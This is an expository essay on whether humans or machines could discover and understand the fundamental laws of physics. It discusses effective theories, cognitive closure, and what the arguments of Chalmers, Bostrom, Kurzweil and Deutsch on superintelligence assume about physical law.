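# Whether humans or machines can grasp the fundamental laws of nature

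## What it would mean to grasp a fundamental law

Physicists explain an enormous range of events with a few laws, and many of those laws follow from deeper ones. For example, the gas laws follow from the motion of molecules, which follows from quantum mechanics. The fundamental laws of nature are the ones that don't follow from any others. Physicists do not have a complete set of them. Philosophers have long disputed whether humans could ever find and understand such a set, and the prospect of machines more intelligent than people has widened the dispute to include whether those machines could do so if humans cannot.

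### Fundamental laws and effective theories

A fundamental law is a law of nature that does not follow from any deeper law. In *Laws of Physics* (2023), the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen defines the fundamental laws of a world as the basic postulates, apart from the purely mathematical ones, of that world's complete fundamental theory. A theory is complete if all the important regularities, including those of chemistry and biology, follow from it, and fundamental if it does not itself follow from another true theory. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is not fundamental, since it follows from the physics of molecules. Classical mechanics is not fundamental in our world either, but the same equations would be fundamental in a world without quantum effects.

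Philosophers disagree about what a law is. Followers of David Hume hold that laws are efficient summaries of how matter happens to be arranged in space and time. Most of their opponents hold that laws govern what happens. Chen, one of these opponents, argues that laws govern by limiting what can happen. Neither view settles whether a mind could find the laws, and both need a further principle, such as a preference for simple laws, to explain how anyone could come to know one.

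Most of the laws that people actually use are effective theories. An effective theory is accurate within a range of energies or sizes, whatever deeper law lies beneath it. Chemistry is the example in *The Effective Field Theorist's Approach to Gravitational Dynamics* (2016): a chemist can model reactions with electrons and electric forces and never mention quarks. A simpler case, from *Building light nuclei from neutrons, protons, and pions*, is the school formula for the energy it takes to lift a mass m to a height h, ΔU = mgh. Newton's law of gravity gives a longer expression, in which R is the radius of the Earth:

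ΔU = mgh × R/(R + h) = mgh × (1 − h/R + h²/R² − …)

For a book lifted to a high shelf, the extra terms change the answer by less than one part in a million. At an altitude of 400 kilometers, the school formula, mgh, gives a value about 6 percent too large. For a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, more than five Earth radii above the ground, the series does not converge and mgh is useless.

Newton's law is in turn an effective theory within general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. Einstein's equations reduce to Newton's where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly. They add corrections where gravity is strong, so *Consistency of Scalar and Vector Effective Field Theories* (2023) uses the two theories to illustrate how a theory stops being accurate outside its range. The classic evidence is the orbit of Mercury, the planet closest to the Sun, which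 rotates by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law predicts. General relativity accounts for the excess.

Astronomers had used Newton's law for more than a century and a half before Mercury's orbit revealed the error. Practical success is therefore poor evidence that no deeper law lies beneath the one in use. An effective theory contains numbers, such as g, that can be measured without being explained. Nobody needs the mass of the Earth to use mgh, and years of using it would reveal little about why g has its value. Many physicists now expect their best theories to be effective theories too. *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023) examines an approach on which even the most successful theories break down beyond some energy, and *Emergence* (2025) lists general relativity among the effective theories. Quite possibly, nobody has yet written down a fundamental law.

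### What physics has and what it lacks

Two theories cover nearly everything physicists have measured in the laboratory. The Standard Model is the tested quantum theory of all known particles and of three of the four known forces: electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces. General relativity covers the fourth, gravity. At ordinary energies a quantum version of general relativity works well as an effective theory, so people overstate the trouble when they call the two theories incompatible, as they often do. *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) counts this quantum version, together with the Standard Model, as part of a single "Core Theory". Physicists expect this combination to fail near the Planck scale, the energy of about 10^19 GeV at which quantum effects of gravity should become strong. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, reaches roughly 10^4 GeV.

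Physicists still lack an established theory of quantum gravity, which would describe gravity where quantum effects matter. The best-known candidate is string theory, in which particles are vibrations of tiny strings. Wolchover (2026) reports in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* that physicists still dispute whether it can describe the actual world. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London doubts that gravity has to be quantum. His proposal, described in the Bulgarian article *Изтъкнат физик* (Fakti.bg), keeps gravity classical and everything else quantum. No experiment has confirmed it.

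Dark matter is another gap that astronomers have found. It makes up roughly 85 percent of the mass in the universe, according to SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026), and nobody has detected it directly. The team behind LUX-ZEPLIN, a detector with ten tonnes of liquid xenon nearly a mile underground in South Dakota, has recorded one particle interaction that known background processes can hardly explain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Detect a Mysterious Signal That Could Be Dark Matter* gives its significance as 2.6 sigma, or about a half-percent chance that background processes account for it. Particle physicists require 5 sigma to claim a discovery.

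Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. Two teams discovered the effect in 1998 by observing exploding stars (Quanta Magazine, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*, 2026). Dark energy makes up about 70 percent of the universe's total energy, according to *Κοσμική ανατροπή* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that never changes. It fits most observations well, but naive estimates from quantum theory make it many orders of magnitude too large.

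Dark energy may not be constant either. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes in the Full Dark Energy Survey*, estimated the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which for a cosmological constant is always exactly −1. Their best fit is −0.82 ± 0.05 today, with values below −1 in the distant past. The combined data differ from a cosmological constant by 3.0 sigma. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO, CMB, and Type Ia Supernovae data*, found a difference of 2.1 to 3.7 sigma, depending on the supernova sample and the model. These results hint that dark energy changes over time, but the hint is rather unstable. If it holds up, the simplest models with one new field cannot explain it, because the ratio in those models cannot cross −1.

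Some of these gaps may be deeper than others. A new particle could explain dark matter without changing the framework of the Standard Model, whereas quantum gravity probably needs a new framework.

### Five things that "grasp" can mean

Grasping a law can mean stating it, confirming it, using it, explaining it to others, or understanding it intuitively. A mind could do some of these but not others.

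A fundamental law may be very short. Chen writes Newton's theory of gravity as two equations, F = ma and F = GMm/r². A person, or a computer searching through formulas, could write down the correct fundamental law without knowing it was correct. Confirming a law is harder than stating it, because different candidate laws can yield exactly the same data. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2010) adds in *At the Frontier of Knowledge* that no amount of evidence can prove a mathematical description of the world true. Even a perfect law, then, can be confirmed only to a degree short of certainty.

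A theory can be very useful without explaining much. Orthodox quantum mechanics is a recipe for predicting the results of experiments. Physicists represent an experimental setup mathematically, apply the rules, and calculate the probabilities of the possible results. The recipe works extremely well, but Chen calls the theory's rules about measurement "terrible candidates for laws" because they are disunified and have no proper link to an account of what exists.

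Explaining a law to others is a social achievement. Physics teachers often start by describing the atom as a tiny solar system, show where that picture fails, and then do the same with Niels Bohr's improved version. A community can also grasp an explanation that no member grasps alone. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) say it is likely that no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, although the scientific community does. A machine might one day state a law, confirm it and use it, yet be unable to explain it to any person.

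When Richard Feynman remarked that "nobody understands quantum mechanics", he meant intuitive understanding, since he could calculate with the theory as well as anyone alive. Even in quantum mechanics, people have this intuition to different degrees. An expert often senses that a result is wrong before doing the detailed calculation, while a beginner can only trust the mathematics.

Boudry and colleagues draw the most important distinction here, between representational access and imaginative understanding. Representational access is the ability to produce an accurate theory of some part of the world. Imaginative understanding is an intuitive grasp of a theory, beyond the ability to state and use it. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can prove that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, and can work out its symmetries and its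 projections into three dimensions, but probably none of them can picture it the way everyone can picture a cube. Curved space-time is a physical example. Satellite navigation depends on an accurate theory of it, yet physicists do not imagine the curvature as effortlessly as they imagine an apple falling from a tree. An engineer who wants to build something with a new law needs representational access but can do without imaginative understanding.

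### Closure, walls and swamps

Cognitive closure is the condition of a mind whose make-up prevents it from forming or grasping the correct theory of something. The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the standard definition in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* A mind of type M is cognitively closed to a property P exactly when "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp of P", and it is closed to a theory T when it cannot come to understand T. Closure depends on the kind of mind. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and humans have the concept of an electron, which a monkey presumably cannot form. A mind's closure to a property is not evidence that the property is unreal, since the invisible parts of the spectrum are as real as the visible ones.

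McGinn intended the definition for consciousness, which he thought humans would never explain. He was less pessimistic about physics, remarking in a footnote that one might place the stranger parts of quantum theory and cosmology "just within the bounds of human intelligibility".

Boudry and colleagues object that McGinn's definition conflates a species' inability to form the correct theory with the lesser problem of having the theory but finding it baffling. McGinn claims that the correct theory of consciousness is out of human reach, but much of his evidence is the confusion people feel when they think about the subject. People feel the same confusion about quantum mechanics, an extremely accurate theory that physicists already have. This is a good objection to treating bafflement as evidence that a theory is out of reach, but it leaves open whether humans are unable to represent some laws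 for other reasons.

Talk of closure also suggests a point past which no effort brings any progress. Boudry and colleagues call this a hard limit. They compare a soft limit to a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the one before but no particular step is the last. Max Planck, a founder of quantum theory, had complained that every advance in science makes the next task harder. Boudry and colleagues think a soft limit is more likely, largely because people extend their minds with writing, mathematics, computers and one another. But a soft limit can be as bad as a hard one on any timescale people care about, since a law that would take ten thousand years of work to find will still be unknown a century from now.

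### Knowing the laws and predicting the world

A mind could know every fundamental law and still predict very little. To predict where the planets will be next year, an astronomer needs their current positions and velocities as well as the law of gravity. Chen calls this conditional prediction. Given the complete state of the universe at one time, deterministic laws in principle fix its state at every other time. Only a very unusual theory, whose laws permitted exactly one possible history, would remove the need for a known starting state. Some proposals in quantum cosmology aim for such a theory.

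Even if a law determines a phenomenon in principle, knowing the law may not be enough to predict it. Most particle physicists believe that chemistry follows from the Standard Model, as Hossenfelder observes, but they are far from deriving it, and even further from deriving biology. In chaotic systems, small errors in the starting data grow until a forecast is worthless. People can also make predictions without knowing the fundamental laws, as chemists did when they predicted reactions long before anyone had heard of quarks.

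### Three answers

Writers on what minds can understand give three main answers to whether the fundamental laws can be grasped. One is that every sufficiently capable mind, including the human mind, can grasp them. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, quoted by Boudry and colleagues, argued that a world in which evolution produces intelligent creatures must be intelligible. Boudry and colleagues lean the same way, though they do not rule out that inquiry will someday stop.

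Another answer is that humans cannot grasp some laws, but machines perhaps can. McGinn's comparison of rats, monkeys and people allows for this, since a machine need not share the make-up that limits humans.

The remaining answer is that no finite mind can fully grasp the laws. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that the internal structure of any finite cognitive system restricts the thoughts it can have, so the idea of a mind without limits is incoherent. If he was right, even a better machine would be unable to have some thoughts, though these would differ from the ones humans cannot have. His argument does not establish whether grasping any fundamental law requires such thoughts.

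## What arguments about superintelligence and transhumanism assume about physical law

Superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Writers on both subjects expect science to advance enormously, but most of their arguments depend on much less than someone finding the fundamental laws.

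### Three assumptions

An author who argues about a future technology may assume that engineers could build it using the laws physicists already know. A more ambitious assumption is that some mind, human or artificial, can discover the laws that are still unknown. A further assumption is that people can understand those laws, whoever or whatever discovers them.

None of these implies another. Known physics could be enough to build every machine anyone will ever want, even if quantum gravity remains unknown forever. A machine could discover the theory of quantum gravity without any person being able to follow it. Or the theory could be easy to understand, but nobody ever discovers it because the evidence is out of reach.

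People can sometimes build a technology that depends on an unknown physical law, because they can stumble on an effect and exploit it before anyone explains it. Engineers built working steam engines more than a century before physicists formulated thermodynamics, and sailors steered by compass for centuries without a theory of magnetism. People are much less likely to stumble on an effect that appears only near the Planck scale and exploit it.

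To find out what an argument really needs, one can take an assumption away and check whether the conclusion still follows.

### The intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good published the best-known argument for superintelligence in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes this argument in *The Singularity* and rebuilds it as a series of premises.

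In Chalmers's version, AI means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ a system more intelligent than any human, and AI++ a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that, unless something such as a war or a ban intervenes, there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

The step to AI++ relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, each generation can make at least as large an improvement as the one before, and enough generations will produce superintelligence. If it fails, the gains can shrink too quickly for the machines ever to get there. For example, if the first generation gained 10 percent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and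 so on forever, the machines would end up only about 21 percent more intelligent than when they started.

The main argument that there will be AI at all is that the brain is a machine and that people will one day be able to simulate it closely. Chalmers adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. It also did so without any knowledge of physics being involved, so nobody needs to know the fundamental laws to make a mind. A brain runs on chemistry and electricity, which effective theories describe very well.

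The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If so, known physics might not be enough to simulate it. Chalmers answers that an artificial system could use the same processes. This is a good answer, but if Penrose were right, the builders would have to discover the relevant physics or copy the brain's materials without understanding them.

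Physics also limits how fast and intelligent machines can become. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which computers double in speed with every two years of research, as experienced by researchers who are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. He grants that relativity and quantum mechanics rule this out, and that a finite supply of energy would do so even in a classical universe. He claims instead that speed and intelligence might go "to the limits of what is physically possible", and that human brains are probably nowhere near those limits. The entry *intelligence explosion* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss such scenarios, also describes the rise as ending at physical limits.

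The argument for superintelligence assumes that known physics allows minds well above the human level, but it doesn't depend on discovering new laws. An undiscovered law could raise or lower the limit on intelligence, but could hardly put it below the level of the human brain, which already exists.

An intelligence explosion might not complete physics, either. Chalmers separates a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, from a capacity H that people care about, such as the ability to do science. An explosion in G also produces one in H if G "loosely tracks" H, meaning that any level of H, however high, is guaranteed by some level of G. If the ability to find fundamental laws has a maximum, perhaps because the evidence runs out, more programming ability cannot raise it past that point. The machines could then become extraordinary programmers and very good physicists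 without finding the last laws. Chalmers calls such failures correlation obstacles. He suspects that enough abilities rise together to make an explosion interesting, but he leaves open how closely they are correlated. Anyone who expects superintelligence to finish physics must therefore also assume that it would discover the remaining laws.

### Bostrom on what physics allows

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) makes a broader claim in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually have every important basic capability that "some possible technology" could give them.

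Bostrom counts a technology as "possible" if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Presumably he means the laws that actually hold, including any that nobody knows. If the true theory of quantum gravity permits a source of energy that no known theory hints at, the conjecture implies that a civilization that keeps developing technology will eventually have it, provided the capability is important enough. Nobody is likely to stumble on such a source, so somebody would probably have to discover the theory first. The conjecture, as worded, therefore depends on such discoveries being made.

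Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false, because some technology might be so hard to develop that it would stay out of reach however long people tried. A technology that depended on a law that no mind could grasp would be an example. But the conjecture concerns important basic capabilities, not particular technologies, and a different technology may provide the same capability. The entry *Technological completion conjecture* on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, restates the claim to cover all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. That version is harder to defend because it is no longer limited to important basic capabilities.

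A more modest version of the conjecture needs only known physics. Bostrom recommends a method the engineer Eric Drexler named theoretical applied science, which uses simulations and established laws to study systems that nobody can build yet. One could restrict the conjecture to capabilities this method shows to be possible, which include most of what interests him. For example, he calculates that people who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average. Stopping aging is a problem in biology, and nobody expects it to depend on quantum gravity.

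In his account, uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, would require a detailed scan of the brain, a reconstruction of its network of neurons, and a computer powerful enough to run it. The better the scan and the more powerful the computer, the less the engineers would need to understand about how the brain works.

Bostrom also argues that difficulty alone is unlikely to stop technology for good, because people will eventually finish a hard project if it divides into many feasible steps. This reasoning suits engineering better than it suits fundamental physics. Nobody knows whether a series of feasible steps leads from the energies of the Large Hadron Collider to the Planck scale.

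Technological maturity is Bostrom's term for a state in which a civilization has attained nearly all the capabilities that physics allows. In *Deep Utopia* (2024) he asks how good life would be in such a state. According to the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*, the book outlines technologies that he considers physically possible and available at technological maturity. His question still applies as long as known physics permits these technologies. If undiscovered laws permit more, maturity is further away than it looks, but people would still face the problem of what to do with their lives. However, a civilization that didn't know the fundamental laws could never be certain it had reached maturity, because an unknown law might allow further capabilities.

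### Better brains and faster computers

Bostrom's essay *Transhumanist Values* (2005) is about the kinds of life people might gain by changing themselves. He supposes that the thoughts and experiences available to humans are a tiny part of those that are possible. He also suggests that human brains may limit which philosophical and scientific truths people can discover. So he doubts the assumption that people, at least as they are now, can grasp the fundamental laws of nature.

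The essay's main conclusion is that the wider range of lives is worth exploring. This assumes that better brains are possible and that some of the new experiences would be valuable. The conclusion would still hold if no improved mind could ever find the fundamental laws, since longer life, better memory, richer emotions and deeper music do not depend on finding them. Such a limit would weaken the hope for scientific truths beyond human reach, but most of science consists of effective theories, and improved minds could still find many of those.

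Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, argues from trends. As Bostrom explains, the central premise of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is "the law of accelerating returns", the claim that technological progress is exponential. It is not a law of physics. Kurzweil plots the performance of computers, communications and biotechnology, finds that it doubles roughly every two years, and extrapolates to a singularity, a transformation of human life by technology, around 2045.

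Kurzweil's trend lines can continue long enough only if known physics allows computers much better than those of 2005. His argument doesn't require anyone to discover a fundamental law, unless he wants the growth to continue beyond the limits of known physics. The argument is weaker on other points. Bostrom doubts that the trends will last and objects that Kurzweil has picked fast-moving fields, while the world economy takes roughly 20 years to double. Chalmers thought the main obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms, and we can't predict progress on that from trends in hardware.

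### Fuller and the mind of God

The sociologist Steve Fuller claims that transhumanism inherits a religious faith that humans can understand the world. "Transhumanism is about the Image of God," he told a transhumanist conference in 2019, according to the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Image of God*. In a passage reproduced on the blog Communicate Science, he identifies the intelligence behind nature with "the mind of a version of the Abrahamic God". He thinks scientists aspire to enter that mind because God created them in his image. The Vision interview *In the Image and Likeness of God* presents him as arguing that people's ability to understand the world rests on faith in a Creator.

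Fuller traces the idea to the medieval theologian John Duns Scotus. According to a 2013 essay on the LSE blog, Fuller reads Scotus as holding that God's attributes, such as knowledge, differ from the human versions only in degree, and Thomas Aquinas as holding that they differ in kind. This resembles the distinction between soft and hard limits on human knowledge. If the difference is one of degree, people can keep getting closer to a complete understanding, perhaps with the help of technology, but if it is one of kind, no enhancement will close the gap.

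Fuller's theology depends on humans being able to understand the laws of nature. If humans could not understand some of those laws, they would not share in the mind that made the world, at least not in the way he supposes. Enhancement might preserve the idea, but only the enhanced mind would then resemble God's.

There is some evidence for his historical claim, which can be true even if the theology is false. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Max More lists the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola among the movement's precursors. In 1486, Pico described God as leaving humanity free to choose its own form. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* gives more space to a secular precursor, the Enlightenment's belief in human rationality and science.

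Most transhumanists today don't hold the faith that Fuller attributes to their tradition. Max More reports that the vast majority identify with no religion, and that a 2005 pilot study found religious people less likely to accept transhumanist ideas. He is sympathetic to critical rationalism, a theory of knowledge derived from Karl Popper, in which people make conjectures and criticize them, and no belief is beyond question. A critical rationalist can treat the intelligibility of the world as a conjecture that has done well so far but may yet fail.

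Some transhumanists are less careful. Metanexus' *Engaging Transhumanism* describes a manifesto by Simon Young that rejects skepticism about human knowledge and holds that science gives a true description of objective reality. Fuller could fairly ask Young how he knows this. But Young could make the weaker claim that science provides effective theories, which are enough for medicine and engineering.

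The table sets out what each argument needs and what would happen to it if no mind could ever find the missing laws.

| Argument | What it needs from physics | If nobody can find the missing laws |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Chalmers) | Room in known physics for minds well above the human level | Survives |
| Technological completion conjecture (Bostrom) | Discovery, for any important capability that depends on an unknown law | Fails for those capabilities only |
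| Technological maturity in *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom) | Known physics that permits the technologies he considers | Survives, but nobody could be sure of having reached maturity |
| *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom) | The possibility of better brains | Survives, with less hope for science |
| Singularity from trends (Kurzweil) | Room in known physics for much better computers | Survives |
| Inherited faith in an intelligible world (Fuller) | Human understanding | The history survives and the theology does not |

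### Limited minds in a knowable world

Transhumanists tend to be optimistic about science despite their low opinion of the human brain. More observes that many of them are preoccupied with biases and poor shortcuts in human thinking. Yet he also quotes the Principles of Extropy, an early transhumanist statement that calls for removing biological and psychological limits and for "growing in healthy directions without bound". If human minds are so poor, it seems strange for them to be confident that better minds could understand the world.

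This is consistent, because what is closed to one kind of mind may be open to another, as McGinn's rats and monkeys illustrate. Chalmers reasons this way about consciousness in *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries on his article of the same title. He suggests that the problem may be too hard for humans but that their superintelligent descendants may still make progress on it.

The two beliefs are consistent, but it is reasonable to hold both only if whatever stops humans is peculiar to humans. Some human limits clearly are. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, their neurons are slow, and they die a few decades after mastering their subject. Technology might change all of that. Other limits would also apply to improved minds. Fodor's argument that the structure of a mind restricts its thoughts applies to every finite mind. And if physicists are stuck because they cannot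 reach the energies where the evidence lies, a person with a better brain would lack the same evidence. A transhumanist who cites limits like these to show that people need improving also gives a reason to doubt that improvement will be enough.

These arguments also assume that limited minds can build better ones. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected that people would need complete knowledge of themselves to design something more intelligent. Chalmers replies that they could copy a brain by brute force and work out the theory later, or use machine learning or artificial evolution, which need not follow the route that human intelligence took. This seems right, since natural selection produced intelligence without a designer, and a designed process can likewise produce abilities that its designers lack and do not understand.

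Transhumanists can also expect less of science without giving up much of their position. More describes perpetual progress as a continual process that does not aim at perfection, and he notes that one or two transhumanist writers have challenged even this. Knowledge could improve forever and still never include the fundamental laws, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … keeps growing but never passes 1. Physicists would then keep finding better effective theories.

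Enhancement makes it unclear what counts as human understanding. Suppose a physicist with a brain implant understood quantum gravity, and nobody without an implant could. For his argument, Chalmers counts people with such implants as artificial systems, though he accepts that in the near term everyone would call them human. A transhumanist would probably say that a human had understood the theory, but people who ask whether humans can grasp the fundamental laws usually mean unenhanced humans.

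### How much intelligence the arguments require

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, that people who expect AI to keep improving itself rely on "the essential belief that intelligence has an infinite scale", and he finds no evidence for it. Temperature, speed, space and time are all finite, he argues, so intelligence probably is too, and humans may already be at or near the maximum. He also denies that intelligence is a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence.

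The analogy with physical quantities is weak, because cosmologists do not know whether space is finite. More importantly, neither Good's argument nor Chalmers's version requires an infinite scale. Chalmers says that a limited number of improvements, perhaps 100, would be enough if together they amounted to superintelligence. He also does not need a single measure of intelligence, because he can make the argument about programming ability or any other capacity that amplifies itself.

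In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. He argued that speed alone is not enough, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Returns may also diminish, so that a machine could improve itself infinitely many times without ever doubling its intelligence. Or the problems may get harder faster than the machines improve. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called this the complexity brake, and Walsh mentioned that some people think theoretical physics is running into it.

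Walsh adds that physics and mathematics limit what machines can do. No machine can send a signal faster than light or predict when a given radioactive atom will decay. More computing power cannot make an undecidable problem decidable, because no single algorithm can answer all of such a problem's yes-or-no questions correctly. He sees no reason to think that humans are close to the upper limit of intelligence, or that the limit must be far above them.

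Chalmers argues that evolution did not select for the best possible mind, so it would be surprising if it had happened to stop near the maximum. In answer to an objection about what computers can compute, he points out that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, so we can infer little from something's class about how intelligent it can be. He also notes that speed can make up for a good deal. A machine that did in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond any human institution, even if a human could have had each of its thoughts.

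In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala treats intelligence largely as the ability to learn, from little data, which actions will achieve a goal. The world limits this ability, since for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements. But humans are not necessarily near these limits, and Sotala concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

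These replies are enough to defend the idea of an intelligence explosion against the charge that it assumes unlimited intelligence. They give less support to the expectation that a superintelligence will find the fundamental laws. A machine only has to be better than people to outcompete them, but no one knows how intelligent it would have to be to find a given law. Even a mind as far above Einstein as he was above a mouse could fall short.

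A superintelligence might also lack the data. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He writes that physicists who were a thousand times more intelligent but had no collider "will know nothing new" about subatomic particles. That is too strong, because a better theory can come from old data. In 1915 Einstein explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. But Kelly is closer to the truth than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has claimed that a superintelligence might think of general relativity after seeing three frames of a falling apple. Einstein's explanation relied on decades of precise observations of Mercury, which a more intelligent physicist would also have needed.

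## The view that humans and machines can explain every law

The most optimistic view is that people, and the machines they may build, can understand every law of physics. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that people can understand anything that has an explanation, so no machine could understand something that people inherently cannot. Boudry and colleagues argue more cautiously that people keep extending their minds with tools, and that nobody has shown where this must end.

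### From universal computers to universal explainers

Deutsch made his argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). It starts from Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that a single machine, given enough time and memory, can run every program that any other computer can run. Computer scientists call such a machine universal. Anyone with a pencil can imitate one by following simple instructions one at a time, so a human brain must be at least as powerful. Deutsch says in Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, that the brain cannot be more powerful, because no model of computation is. Brains and computers can therefore carry out the same computations and differ only in speed and memory.

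People can make up those differences. If someone built a computer that thought faster than a brain, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. In a different interview, *David Deutsch*, Patel asked Deutsch about a subtler worry, that an alien brain might have a special part for concepts that people lack. Deutsch replied that such a part would still have to exchange signals with the rest of the brain. A device that computed the same signals could do the same job, and a person fitted with it would gain the concepts.

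Deutsch next conjectures that people are universal explainers, beings that can understand anything that has an explanation. He considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by saying that the goddess Persephone had to spend part of each year in the underworld, but another god in her place would account for winter just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation, because changing the tilt would also change the predicted length of the day at different latitudes.

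Deutsch compares the origin of universal explainers to the history of numerals, according to *Book Review*, a summary of his book. The ancient Greek system could not express numbers above a certain size, but ten digits and a rule about their positions are enough to write any whole number. Deutsch thinks humans acquired the ability to explain in a similar jump. In his view, a mind that can create explanations at all can create any of them.

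He expects artificial intelligence to arrive by the same kind of jump. In a passage reproduced in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, he guesses that every AI is "a person: a general-purpose explainer". By AI he means what most people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He does not count language models, which he finds very useful but considers almost the opposite of AGI.

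The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality could be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if human brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply more of it. If they lack something that no tool could supply, he argues, then part of the world cannot be explained, and to believe that is to appeal to the supernatural. He considers belief in a realm that only superhumans could explain no better than belief in the myth of Persephone.

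If all of this is right, people and AIs can understand exactly the same things. An AI might discover the theory of quantum gravity sooner, but people could learn it too. The AI's speed would help with only some of the work, since an astronomer who needs three years of satellite data has to wait three years however fast she thinks.

### Running a program and understanding it

Deutsch's idea of universal explainers does not follow from the Church–Turing thesis alone, although some of his supporters treat it as a consequence of computer science. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* says the idea "falls out of" the thesis, which is roughly the claim that a universal machine can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can. The thesis is about which programs a brain could run with enough time and memory. Deutsch also needs the premise that the program human brains already run can get from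 what people know now to every other explanation.

Deutsch's remarks about apes show why he needs the extra premise. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone changed its neurons intricately enough. Yet no ape understands quantum theory, so a brain can have adequate hardware and still run a program that will never understand something. Humans might also be running a program that can never understand some things a better program could. Deutsch would presumably answer that humans, unlike apes, can improve their own programs by learning. That is plausible, but it is the extra premise, and nothing Turing proved supports it. In the book, Deutsch is more careful than some of his supporters. He grants that there could be levels of universality between AI and the universal explainer, and only "tentatively" assumes there are none.

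Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, and asked whether they could all explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, but that they lack the software, meaning habits and background knowledge that their circumstances never led them to acquire. This may well be true of many of them. But if Deutsch can attribute every failure to understand to a lack of the right learning, no failure can count against his theory.

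Rees replied to Deutsch in a 2017 essay, *Is There a Limit to Scientific Understanding?* He accepted that any process is computable in principle, but objected that computing something is different from having insight into it. His example was the Mandelbrot set. A number c belongs to the set if starting from 0 and repeatedly squaring the result and adding c gives numbers that stay within bounds forever. For c = −1 the numbers are 0, −1, 0, −1, …, so −1 belongs. For c = 1 they are 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, …, so 1 does not. Plotted on the plane of complex numbers, the set forms a shape with endlessly fine detail. A few lines of code can draw it, but nobody who knew only the rule could picture the shape the way people picture a square.

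Rees is right that running a program does not bring insight. But his example is weaker evidence against Deutsch than it looks, because the rule corresponds to the law and the shape to the world that the law governs. Anyone who can multiply complex numbers can learn the rule in a few minutes, though people cannot see all its consequences at once. Mathematicians have also learned a lot about the shape without picturing all of it, for instance that it is in one piece. The example would be stronger evidence if the fundamental laws were as intricate as the shape.

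Deutsch answered a similar challenge in an interview excerpted in *Physicist David Deutsch has some interesting ideas* (2021). The economist Tyler Cowen said that he would never understand the distribution of the prime numbers, whatever anyone proved about it. Deutsch replied that this was "the wrong standard", because nobody fully understands anything. When he calls the universe comprehensible, he means that people can always understand it better. This standard is sensible, but it makes his conclusion weaker than it sounds, because people could understand a law better every century and still never understand it well enough to use it.

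Deutsch's own experience shows that someone can follow a procedure without fully understanding it. Grover's algorithm would let a quantum computer find one item among a million in about 800 steps, where an ordinary search would take 500,000 on average. Deutsch helped found quantum computing, but he told Sana that he has no intuition of why the algorithm works, even though he can go through it line by line and prove that it does. He has representational access to it but lacks some imaginative understanding.

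### Closed laws and the supernatural

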